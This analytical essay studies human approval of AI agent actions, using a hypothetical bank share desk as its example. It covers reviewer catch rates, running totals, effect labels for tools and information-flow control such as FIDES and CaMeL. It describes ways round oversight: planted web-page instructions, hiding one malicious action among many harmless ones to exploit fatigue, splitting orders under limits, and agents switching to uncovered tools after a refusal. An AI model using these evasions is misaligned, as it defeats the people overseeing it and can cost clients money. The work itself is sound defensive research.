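Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 88 per cent of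 these participants allowed it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 per cent.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. For example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file containing the full invoices. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen.

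| | People deciding on each request | Share of requests that were bad | Bad ones caught | Good ones wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most detailed screen | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but reviewers did worst where bad requests were rarest. This is worrying for the share desk, where nearly all orders should be fine. Hossain and colleagues expect habitual approval to become the main risk when violations are rare.

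A fourth study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people notice a compromised agent, but did not ask them to approve individual actions. Its 303 participants worked with agents under attack, such as a recruiting assistant misled by a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6 per cent of those who saw a single warning at the start noticed anything odd, compared with 20 per cent of those with a constant reminder and 25 per cent of those with an alert that interrupted their work. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, which makes this comparison less certain. Participants with technical expertise did no better than the others. A desk head's knowledge of shares may therefore not help her much if a web page has misled the agent's research.

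### Older research on automation bias

These results fit much older research, which is only background here because it mostly concerns other kinds of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews this research. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. They also become complacent when a system rarely fails, and they are more likely to agree with its answer if they see it before forming their own.

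In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are less prepared when they have to step in. If the agent does all the research on ACME, the desk head may gradually lose the familiarity with the company that would have helped her notice an odd order.

Research on consent screens supports the same conclusion. Hossain and colleagues cite work from 2010 and 2012 which found that few users paid attention to permission screens when installing apps, and that people gave little thought to accepting dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate.

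### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the desk head receives 200 requests a day, of which 1 per cent are bad. Suppose also that she catches 60 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones.

```
Bad requests:     200 × 0.01  =    2     of which executed:   2 × 0.40    =  0.80
Good requests:    200 − 2     =  198     of which rejected:   198 × 0.02  =  3.96
```

In a year of 250 trading days, the bank executes 200 bad orders and the reviewer rejects 990 good ones. About three in four of her rejections are mistakes. She approves 97.4 per cent of all requests, close to the rate among Claude Code's users, so people who approve that often could still be fairly good reviewers.

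Now suppose the bank asks her about only the riskiest 50 requests a day and lets the other 150 run within its automatic limits. If those 50 include 90 per cent of the bad requests, she reviews 1.8 of the 2 bad ones, and the other 0.2 run without review.

| | Requests reviewed | Bad ones caught among those reviewed | Bad orders executed per day | Good orders rejected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
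| Review everything | 200 | 60% | 0.80 | 3.96 |
| Review the riskiest quarter, equally carefully | 50 | 60% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Review the riskiest quarter, more carefully | 50 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Review a random quarter | 50 | 60% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

If she is no more careful than before, the bank executes slightly more bad orders but rejects far fewer good ones. If she uses the time to catch 80 per cent, it does better on both counts. In general, let *s* be the share of bad requests that reach her and *c* the share of those that she catches. Asking less often is safer than reviewing everything if

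```
s × c  >  0.60
```

With *s* = 0.9, she has to catch more than two thirds. If she receives a random quarter of the orders, *s* is 0.25, and even perfect reviewing can't make up for the bad orders she never receives.

### Do reviewers improve when they get fewer requests?

The best evidence that they do is the drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study. As a rough illustration, a reviewer who caught 17 per cent of the bad requests among the first 50 requests of the day and 5 per cent among the next 150 would average 8 per cent. If she received only 50 requests, containing 90 per cent of the bad ones, she would catch about 15 per cent of all bad requests, which is nearly twice as many but still very few.

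In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a human reviewer using 125 actions of coding agents. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests exceeds a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum reliability of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 50 requests, 39 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received all actions, but only 22 per cent when the reviewer received the riskiest 72 per cent of them. Turan stresses that this follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people.

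An attacker could also exploit approvers' fatigue. In the same simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a system that asked for approval of nearly every action, an attacker who hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones had a 40 per cent chance of getting it approved. For the share agent, a planted web page might prompt many small, sensible orders before a harmful one. Limiting the number of open requests would make this harder.

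Yan's results are less encouraging. In one group, a language model decided 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to participants, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for those who decided on all 18 actions themselves. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't refute the idea that fatigue matters, but it suggests that reducing the number of requests doesn't help people who aren't tired.

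A third group wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but this gave little protection because they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about. People who decided on every action approved 40 per cent. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because the third group was asked only about actions covered by its own "ask" rules.

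Choosing the right requests is difficult too. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17 per cent of them. If the bank used a filter with that error rate, *s* would be 0.83, and the desk head would have to catch more than 72 per cent of the bad requests it selected to match the results of reviewing every request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

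### Show the action and its effect

Hossain and colleagues used four screens to test how much the display matters. The simplest gave a short description of the action. The second added the call's exact arguments, the third added the user's original instructions and a full log, and the fourth organised the same facts around the action's consequence.

| What the screen displayed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
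|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log as well | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who saw more information approved fewer bad actions and wrongly rejected slightly more good requests. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the consequence screen, is uncertain. The adjusted rate of bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The case for showing reviewers the facts is therefore stronger than the case for any particular arrangement.

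Showing a command's exact arguments doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative approval prompts in 31 reports. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, recommends displaying the recipient, the exact change, the money at stake, the consequences, and a visible way to refuse or ask a question. For order 17, the screen could state that the purchase would use up to $25,500 of client A's $40,000 in cash. The bank's software should calculate this from the order itself, because a misled agent may write a misleading summary. The gate should accept the approval only for the order on the screen.

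### A second reviewer and planted tests

None of these experiments measured what a second human reviewer adds. If two people each independently caught 60 per cent of the bad orders and either could stop an order, together they would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. The bank would execute 0.32 bad orders a day instead of 0.80, but it would reject 7.8 good ones instead of 4.

However, two approvers' mistakes are probably not independent. In Anthropic's study, human testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands overall, but only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 that auto mode missed. People and software apparently found some of the same commands hard to catch, and two traders with the same training may have even more of these in common. The bank should at least hide the first person's decision from the second, so that the second doesn't just follow it.

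Evidence better supports using planted test cases to measure whether approvers catch bad actions than to help them catch more. Tsipursky suggests a simulation in which the agent presents a convincing purchase and then quietly changes an important term, to test whether employees notice. Anthropic's study shows that such a test is practical on a large scale. The bank could queue a fake order for 5,000 shares when the client had asked for 500, and have the gate discard it whatever the desk head decides.

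It would need patience, though. To estimate a catch rate of about 60 per cent to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the bank needs

```
n  =  1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1²  ≈  92 planted orders
```

At one a day, that takes more than four months. Planted orders may also make reviewers more alert, but this evidence doesn't establish it. In Li and colleagues' study, over 90 per cent of participants who had noticed a risk said they would be more cautious in future, but this doesn't show that they became more cautious.

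### What review costs

Pan's figure of 70 to 75 per cent for human oversight comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* and is a share of the banking agent's variable costs only. The language model accounts for another 20 to 25 per cent of these, and fixed costs, such as servers and maintenance staff, are extra. McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of the agent's runs for opening bank accounts.

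An agent can be a good investment even when human review is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration, the full cost of taking on a new customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four human teams providing oversight. McKinsey advises companies on such projects and doesn't publish the data behind these estimates, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

Another rough estimate uses the times in Hossain and colleagues' study. At 16.3 seconds each, 200 requests a day take about 54 minutes on the simplest screen. On the consequence screen, 200 requests take about 111 minutes, but 50 take only 28. The bank could therefore send the desk head a quarter as many requests, give her much better information, and still roughly halve her review time. Waiting can also do harm, as AllPath's operator found when prices moved before he approved.

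### Is approval worth keeping if reviewers rarely object?

The accountability that Pan mentions in The Business Times is useful in practice. If a client complains about a trade, the bank can name the person who authorised it and establish what that person knew at the time. The desk head also keeps the power to stop all orders. She may approve every order for six months and then reject them all on the morning a rumour about ACME breaks, so her approval rate for those six months would not show how valuable that power was.

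The objection is that approval can replace control instead of providing it. Tsipursky warns that an extra verification step may create more confidence than accountability. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the one that let the most excessive actions through. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers and employers leave oversight almost entirely to users without giving them the means to do it. It would be unfair to blame the desk head for missing one bad order in 200 if she had only 16 seconds and a one-line description for each.

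The accountability argument therefore holds only if the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse. Pan also wants a bank to be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. The share desk can truthfully tell an auditor that a named person authorises every order above $20,000, but it needs a measured catch rate to claim that this person also catches bad orders.

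## Where do sequence checks miss harm that is spread over several steps?

A sequence check misses harm spread over several steps when its stored state leaves out whatever makes the steps harmful together. The bank's order machine stores the state of each order, so it can't react to the total of five orders. It also can't react to a purchase through a different tool, to steps divided among several agents, or to a misleading report that the desk head read before approving. Better rules can catch much of the harm in the first three cases, but they also hold more legitimate orders for approval. No rule over event names can determine whether the report was accurate.

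A *multi-step plan* is a series of calls whose combined effect matters, although each call may look harmless. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies runs in which every action passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the policy. An ordinary agent can cause such a failure while trying to finish its task, without being taken over or misbehaving in any single step.

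Combinations of tool calls also seem harder to check than single calls. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against written rules. When its developers removed the part that links data sources to destinations, the system still judged single calls correctly but failed on forbidden combinations. Dantas and colleagues found in their survey that runtime checks provide guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a task.

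### Five small orders instead of one large one

Suppose the bank lets the agent place orders of up to $20,000 on its own and sends larger ones to the desk head for approval. An order for 360 ACME shares at $50 costs $18,000, so it runs. If the agent places five such orders, they all run, and the client has committed $90,000 without anyone's approval. The agent may have an ordinary reason to split the purchase, since traders often do this to avoid pushing up the price.

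The narrowest repair is a running total. For each account, the gate stores *u*, the value of all orders that ran without approval in the last 24 hours. When an order of value *v* arrives, the gate applies this rule:

```
u + v ≤ 20,000:   the order runs, and u becomes u + v
u + v > 20,000:   the order waits for the desk head, and u stays the same
```

| Order | Value | With a limit per order | *u* before the order | *u* + *v* | With a running total |
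|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | Runs | $0 | $18,000 | Runs |
| 2 | $18,000 | Runs | $18,000 | $36,000 | Waits |
| 3, 4 and 5 | $18,000 each | Run | $18,000 | $36,000 | Wait |

The second order now waits, but if the approval screen shows only that order, the desk head may approve four harmless-looking $18,000 purchases one after another. The screen also has to show the day's other orders and their total. Pandey and colleagues judge that plain approval for each tool, where a person sees only the current action, catches none of their eight kinds of combined failure. They base this on the design and didn't test it with people, but their judgment fits this case.

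The running total also delays orders nobody would object to. A client might ask for $12,000 of ACME in the morning and $9,000 of government bonds in the afternoon. The bonds bring the total to $21,000, past the limit, so that order waits for approval even though the two purchases are unrelated. If the agent sells $15,000 of one share to pay for $15,000 of another, it has traded $30,000, but the client has invested no new money. The gate could subtract sales from purchases, but then an agent that bought and sold the same share all day might never reach the limit, and the client would pay fees on every trade. With a separate total for each investment, the bond order could go out at once, but the agent could also spend $20,000 on each of fifty investments without approval.

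Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, advertises a use of its agent service that would run into the same problem. A user wants to build a portfolio over several months that is 60 per cent Bitcoin and 20 per cent each of two other cryptocurrencies. The agent can place orders that buy if the market drops by 5, 10 or 15 per cent. If each order is for $8,000 and the market drops 15 per cent in one day, all three go through, for a total of $24,000. The user wanted this, but the record looks the same as one large purchase split into three.

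The rule must also specify when the gate counts such orders. The gate can stop an order only before sending it, so the safe choice is to count all three when the agent places them. The third then waits for approval even if the market never drops far enough to trigger it.

A slow enough plan can still stay under the limit for any fixed period. Under the 24-hour limit, an agent that places one $18,000 order a day can commit $90,000 in five days. Adding a weekly limit of $40,000 would hold the third order, because it would bring the week's total to $54,000. But the longer the period, the more unrelated purchases count towards the same total.

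### Why systems store a number instead of a state

A finite-state machine can keep a running total if it counts in fixed steps. Suppose it counts in thousands of dollars and rounds each order up. The total can then take 21 values, from 0 to 20, so one account needs 21 states. One explicit machine for ten accounts needs a state for every combination of totals:

```
21¹⁰  =  16,679,880,978,201
```

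The machine would need about 16.7 trillion states, without counting the times at which old orders drop out of the 24-hour period. If it counted in cents, even a single account would need 2,000,001 states. Real systems therefore use counters, which in this case are ten stored numbers plus a list of recent orders. The proof that no finite machine can count approvals without limit doesn't apply to this rule, because the $20,000 limit caps every total.

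Counters can fail when two orders arrive at the same moment, because both checks may find a total of $0 and let both orders run. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that runs agents within budgets and solves this problem for computing resources such as tool calls and processor time. Before an operation starts, the software reserves the most that the operation could use, and it corrects the figure afterwards. Without a reservation, a check can reject an operation that is too large, but it can't stop a second operation from using the same budget.

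The bank could do the same with money. For an order of 360 shares at no more than $51 each, the gate would reserve $18,360. If the exchange filled the order at $50, the gate would release $360. If the gate could confirm that the order was never sent, it would release the whole amount. If the connection broke and nobody knew whether the order had been filled, the gate would keep counting the full $18,360. That might hold a later order unnecessarily, but it could not let the total exceed the limit.

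### Running totals in a test and at Coinbase

Pandey and colleagues tested a running total on a calendar task. The user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure, and the agent, based on the open model Qwen3-30B, could exceed it through a series of permitted steps. The researchers ran the task 60 times under each condition:

| Guard | Runs that exceeded the user's consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
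| Compares each action with the purpose of the task | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up everything disclosed so far | 0 of 60 |

Examining each action more closely hardly helped, because no single action looked wrong. The guard with the running total stopped every failure and blocked none of the 120 runs of two harmless control tasks. This confirms that the guard works as designed, but the test doesn't measure how often it would block legitimate work, because the agent never exceeded the limit in the control tasks even without a guard. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit in 60 unguarded runs, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

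On 11 November 2026, Coinbase announced that users can cap the value of each trade an agent makes and the agent's running total over 24 hours, PYMNTS reported in *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). According to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, a trade that would exceed the 24-hour limit doesn't go through. With both caps at $20,000, the first $18,000 order would run and the other four would fail. This is stricter than the bank's rule, which holds the orders but still lets the desk head release them.

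Coinbase enforces the limits on its servers, and users change them through their own login, which requires a password and a second factor, so the agent can't raise its own limits. For an approval rule, the desk's running total needs the same protection, since an agent that could reset *u* to zero would have no limit.

Coinbase also offers an "auto-stop", which reacts to losses instead of trades. If a user sets it to 5 per cent, the agent stops trading once the portfolio has fallen by more than that, and only the user can turn trading back on. This catches harm from a series of small losing trades that stay within the other limits. But it acts only after the loss, and a general market decline can trigger it when the agent has done nothing wrong. If the stop covers sales as well as purchases, the agent also can't sell a share that keeps falling.

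### Another tool with the same effect

The order machine reacts to calls to `execute_order`. Suppose the agent also has a tool called `rebalance_portfolio`, which takes target percentages for an account and places the trades that achieve them. Client A has a portfolio of $500,000, and 10 per cent of it is in ACME. Raising that to 15 per cent costs $25,000, which buys 500 shares:

```
propose(17)   reject(17)   rebalance_portfolio(client A, ACME 15%)
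```

The desk head has rejected order 17 for 500 ACME shares, but client A still gets the shares through a call to `rebalance_portfolio`. The call reaches the gate, but the approval rule doesn't mention that tool. Denying unlisted tools by default would stop the call only until someone listed the tool as routine.

The narrowest repair is to label each tool with its effect and to write the rule about effects:

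```
research_share         reads data
draft_order            writes a draft
execute_order          trades
amend_order            trades
rebalance_portfolio    trades
```

An approval rule for every tool labeled "trades" covers all three tools at the bottom and any later tool with the same label. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system in which the operator gives each consequential tool an effect class, such as deletion or cancellation. The system checks whether the user originally asked for that effect. Text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page, can't count as the user's consent.

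Rules about effects can also carry over from one kind of work to another. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), tools declare whether they remove data, reach other people or move money, so the same policy can apply to a calendar and a shop. The paper studies small models, which can apply such a policy to unfamiliar tools only if they receive the declared effects. Applying the policy is easier for a gate because ordinary code can look up those effects.

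Overlapping rules give some protection when a list is incomplete. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, one attack used a tool that one of the rules didn't guard. A broader rule caught it because the user hadn't requested the action. Another attack changed a password instead of moving money, and a separate rule about passwords caught it.

The label "trades" doesn't show how much a call to `rebalance_portfolio` will trade, so the bank's software has to calculate the orders the call would place and get approval for each order or for the whole list. If the tool can also display a preview without trading, a single label for the tool makes previews wait for approval too.

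Tools with many uses are even harder to label. An email might contain a routine update for a client or an instruction to an outside broker to buy 500 shares. If the bank labels `send_email` as a tool that trades, every email has to wait for approval, and if it doesn't, some trades go through without approval. In the tests of *ToolGuardian*, running the rules took negligible time. Most of the work was in choosing the vocabulary, writing the policies, defining exceptions for legitimate behaviour and checking the resulting decisions.

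Even a correct label may miss an effect that depends on what the agent buys. If a fund has 30 per cent of its money in ACME, buying $60,000 of the fund gives the client another $18,000 of ACME. A limit on ACME purchases catches this only if the gate looks up the fund's holdings, and the bank must decide how small a holding to ignore. Coinbase plans to let users choose which product categories an agent may trade, such as shares but not derivatives. That would rule out many substitutes at once, although a fund that invests heavily in ACME might still count as a permitted product.

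A refusal can lead an agent to try a tool that the rule's author forgot to cover, so the effect of an incomplete rule depends partly on what the agent does next. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer service agents in which a checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that nobody has replicated this study. Rules do not always reduce task completion this way. When Agent-C ran with Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, it completed about as many tasks with its rules as without them, or more.

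### Steps divided among agents or sessions

A correct running total can still fail if the gate stores it in the wrong place. MI9 runs a separate machine for each agent, and Wang and colleagues have it delete a machine when its pattern is complete or the agent's session ends. Firms can configure the deletion, which helps keep the engine's performance predictable. For a rule about an account, though, both design choices lose information:

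```
One total per account:    first order     $18,000   runs
                          second order    $18,000   WAITS, total would be $36,000

One total per agent:      agent 1         $18,000   runs
                          agent 2         $18,000   runs, agent 2's total was $0

One total per session:    morning         $18,000   runs
                          afternoon       $18,000   runs, the morning's total is gone
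```

Many agents start helper agents for parts of a task, so the second case can arise through ordinary division of labour. Giving each agent its own state machine can also block legitimate work. If one agent proposes order 17 and another executes it after approval, the second agent's machine has no record of the approval and blocks the order.

The fix is to store the state under whatever the rule protects, which is the client's account for a spending limit and the order number for an approval. The state also has to last as long as the rule's time limit, even if every agent stops in the meantime. All gates must then use one shared store, which adds delay and creates a single point of failure. If the store doesn't respond, the gates have to hold orders from all agents.

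Some designs deliberately avoid stored state. The access checks in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) need no persistent state, which makes them simpler to run, but the paper acknowledges that a planner can divide a forbidden goal into permitted actions for itself and its helpers, and the checks will allow every one. A bank also cannot rely on agents having no contact with each other, because supposedly isolated agents coordinated in a real incident in July 2026.

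*Agent libOS* counts each operation against the resource budgets of the agent that performs it and every agent above it in the chain that started it. If a trading limit worked this way, an $18,000 order by a helper would also use up $18,000 of the main agent's allowance, so starting another helper wouldn't create a new allowance. However, one busy helper could use up the allowance that the others need. The chain also doesn't link two agents that different employees started separately for the same client, whereas a total per account does.

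Limits on spending are easier to check than limits on the use of information, because amounts can be added up. A bank might forbid an agent to trade in ACME after opening the confidential file about a possible offer. If one agent opens the file and another trades, neither has broken the rule. The bank could apply the rule to the whole group, so that no agent may trade in ACME once any of them has opened the file. This would stop the information from leading to a trade within the group, but it would also block ACME trades by agents that never received it. To apply a narrower rule, the bank would have to track where the information went, which requires checks on data as well as on events.

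Wang and colleagues recognise that several agents can together break a policy even when no single agent's record shows a violation. MI9 is meant to restrict the whole group when this happens, but they describe this feature only in general terms. Shajari leaves harm that agents cause in combination to future work. A running total per account is a practical safeguard against one kind of harm, but a general method for groups of agents is still missing.

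### A report that shapes the approval

In MI9's trading example, a person has to approve the trade but may base the decision on the agent's own risk assessment. Suppose ACME has warned that its profits will fall, and compare these two runs:

```
Run 1:  research_share   write_risk_report(17)   propose(17)   approve(17)   execute(17)
        The report mentions the profit warning, and the desk head accepts the risk.

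Run 2:  research_share   write_risk_report(17)   propose(17)   approve(17)   execute(17)
        The report leaves out the profit warning, and the desk head never learns of it.
```

Both runs contain the same events in the same order. Let *n*(*x*) be the sequence of event names in run *x*. A rule over event names is a function *r* of *n*(*x*) alone, so

```
n(run 1) = n(run 2)   implies   r(n(run 1)) = r(n(run 2))
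```

Such a rule has to allow both runs or stop both, however many states its machine has. Adding the share price, the account or the number of shares to the record wouldn't help, because these are also identical in both runs. This can happen without any deception by the agent, for example if it summarised a long document badly or never found the warning.

The bank could require an event called `report_is_accurate` before the approval, but someone would still have to determine whether the report is accurate. Shajari makes the general point that writing down a requirement doesn't provide protection if nobody can reliably observe whether it has been met. If the agent itself reported the event, the bank would again be trusting the model.

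A more useful rule would have the gate accept an approval of order 17 only if a risk report exists that came from somewhere other than the trading agent. This is a condition on the record, like the one that requires the approver and the requester to be different people. A human analyst could write the report, or the bank could use the approval screen to show company announcements and account data directly from their original sources. An analyst needs time to write the report, and raw announcements take longer to read than a summary. A second language model would save time, but it might miss the same warning if it worked from the same documents. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the independent report is any good.

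The agent may influence the decision before it writes anything. If it looks at 30 companies and proposes only ACME, the desk head can judge ACME but not the other 29. Requiring the agent to list the alternatives would help a little, but she could hardly check them all without redoing the research.

Some harmful influence doesn't appear in the report's text either. Suppose the bank wants to get rid of its own ACME shares, and the agent has access to its holdings. The agent recommends ACME to client A, with accurate facts and sensible reasons. If the bank had held shares in a competitor instead, the agent would have recommended the competitor and supported it equally well. Either recommendation is defensible, so a careful reader of one report wouldn't see that the agent wrongly based its choice on the bank's holdings.

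Like the ban on trades that depend on the confidential file, this requirement is a hyperproperty, so no single run can violate it. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time can't detect any such violation without also raising false alarms.

They also tried this with language models as judges. A scheduling assistant could disclose when its user was free but not why she was busy. In one run she had an ordinary meeting, and in the other she had a confidential interview at the same time. The assistant offered a different slot in each. Nine models reviewed the assistant's actions one at a time, in 30 tests each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three tests. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and one flagged 17. The judges could recognise the problem, but it wasn't present in either run alone.

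In 80 runs of a similar scheduling task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed nothing about the user's reasons. An early analysis appeared to show a leak only because the software counted a word that happened to vary, even though the slots offered were identical. A bank that compares pairs of risk reports would have the same problem, because two reports always differ in wording and someone has to define which differences matter.

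The better fix is to limit what the agent can read. If the agent that writes the recommendation can't see the bank's holdings, the holdings can't influence the recommendation. But the agent also can't use that information for legitimate purposes, and the bank may have to run a second agent for tasks that need it.

### What must the record contain?

To find out whether a better rule would help, the bank can take a harmless run and a harmful run that its current rule treats the same way and look for a difference between their records.

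| Harmless run | Harmful run | What differs | What can respond to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order for $18,000 | Five orders for $18,000 in a day | The total | A counter |
| `rebalance_portfolio` as a preview | `rebalance_portfolio` with trades | The effect of the call | A label, plus code that calculates the trades |
| Two agents buy for two clients | Two agents buy for one client | The account | State that all gates share |
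| The report includes the profit warning | The report leaves it out | The contents of the report | A person or an independent source |
| The bank's holdings don't affect the advice | The bank's holdings do affect it | Possibly nothing in either run alone | Comparisons in testing, or no access to the holdings |

A better rule can handle the first three rows if the bank records the right facts. The fourth needs someone to judge the contents, and the fifth needs either a comparison between runs or a limit on the information the agent has. A monitor could also stop all advice from an agent that has read the bank's holdings, but that would stop harmless advice too.

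### Do narrow tools and hard limits make this harmless?

One reply is that the bank can limit what any plan can do, so it doesn't have to predict or recognise harmful plans or write rules against them. Suppose the agent trades from a separate account that holds $20,000, can't borrow, and can buy only ordinary shares from an approved list. The agent can't lose more than $20,000 of the client's money, however it splits its orders, whichever tools it uses and whatever its reports contain.

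Companies already sell this kind of protection. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* reports that Coinbase wants every agent to have its own isolated account, which the company compares to a budget card. Circle, which issues digital tokens tied to the dollar and the euro, lets customers cap an agent's transfers and restrict them to chosen addresses. If the customer sets no limit, the agent can move 100 dollar tokens a month, or about $1,200 a year. For a private user who can afford to lose that much, an elaborate approval rule would add little.

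A separate account with a fixed amount of money is safer than a trading limit that renews. An agent that may trade $20,000 every 24 hours can trade $5 million over 250 trading days. Most of that would normally be the same money traded repeatedly, but fees and small losses can add up. If the separate account runs out, the agent can't continue until a person adds money, so each top-up is a natural point for approval.

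Spending limits are a weaker safeguard for a bank. A $20,000 limit would be impractical for a fund that routinely places $500,000 orders, and raising it also raises the possible loss. Per-account limits also don't cap the total across clients. If the agent makes the same mistaken $18,000 purchase for 1,000 clients, it spends $18 million while every account stays within its limit. The bank can add a firm-wide limit, but on a busy day that would also hold unrelated orders for clients who had done nothing unusual.

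Some harmful actions, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person, don't use up any budget. A narrower tool can help, for instance one that sends only standard trade confirmations to the client's registered address. But the share agent needs to read research and write reports to be useful, and a tool that sends free text can send almost any information.

Limits are also much less effective if an approval overrides them. The desk head approves orders that are too large for the agent to place alone, and a misleading risk report does the most damage on those orders. The bank can therefore set a second, higher ceiling that applies to approved orders too. If the ceiling for client A's account is $100,000 a day, a bad report could still lead to a bad purchase, but of no more than $100,000 that day. Raising the ceiling would require a separate decision by someone outside the trading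 desk who doesn't rely on the agent's report.

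## What can data tracking, path scoring and plan approval add?

Data tracking can hold a trade if an untrusted web page influenced it. Path scoring can flag a run that resembles earlier bad ones. Plan approval lets the desk head judge five orders together before the agent places any of them. None of these methods can reliably detect that a risk report leaves out a profit warning, although data tracking can show where the report's contents came from.

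### How labels follow data

Security researchers call data tracking *information-flow control*. Every piece of data carries a label, and whatever the agent produces from that data inherits the label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft with two kinds of label. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, the software works out the label of the result:

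```
trusted + trusted      →  trusted
trusted + untrusted    →  untrusted

readers {Ana, Ben, Cleo} + readers {Ben, Cleo, Dev}  →  readers {Ben, Cleo}
```

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. One policy lets a consequential call run only if everything that led to it is trusted. Another lets a message go out only if all its recipients may read its contents. Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to buy 5,000 ACME shares, and the model follows it. The resulting call is untrusted, so the gate can hold it even if no one has recognised the page as malicious.

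Labels also allow a narrower rule for the confidential file about ACME. If only one of two agents has read the file, the rule restricts only that agent's calls, and the other can keep trading for clients. The second agent becomes restricted only if it receives something derived from the file and the messages between agents are also labeled.

A language model mixes everything in its input, so the software has to assume that each output depends on all of it. After the agent has read a single web page, the software must treat every later call as untrusted. If a share-trading agent starts each task with research, the policy would hold every trade for approval.

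### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a share price. Separate software runs the program and uses labels to track where each value came from and who may read it. A hidden instruction on a web page can change the price that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a tool call to the program. Before each call, a policy checks the labels on the values that the call uses.

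The same separation can protect several agents that work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a case where planted text reaches two agents through their tool results. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in both agents, so the text can't change what either one does next.

FIDES is more flexible. It hides a result from the main model only if reading the result would restrict later calls. The main model receives the name of a variable, which it can pass to a tool unread. It can also open the variable and accept the restrictions, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. Suppose a client wants 500 ACME shares if the latest profits beat the forecast:

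```
research_share(ACME)                      →  #page      untrusted, hidden
question about #page:
  "Did profits beat the forecast?"        →  #answer    untrusted, yes or no
open #answer                              →  yes
execute_order(ACME, 500)
```

A policy can make an exception for this trade because a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information. A malicious page can't change which shares the agent buys or how many, but it can turn a "no" into a "yes", which for this client decides a $25,000 purchase. The exception is reasonable for adding a meeting to a calendar, but hardly for a bank's trades.

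### What data tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of which contain planted instructions. These are the results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| | Successful attacks, without → with policy checks | Banking tasks completed, without → with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 → 0 | 98.8% → 37.5% |
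| Agent that never reads tool results | 0 → 0 | 57.4% → 56.3% |
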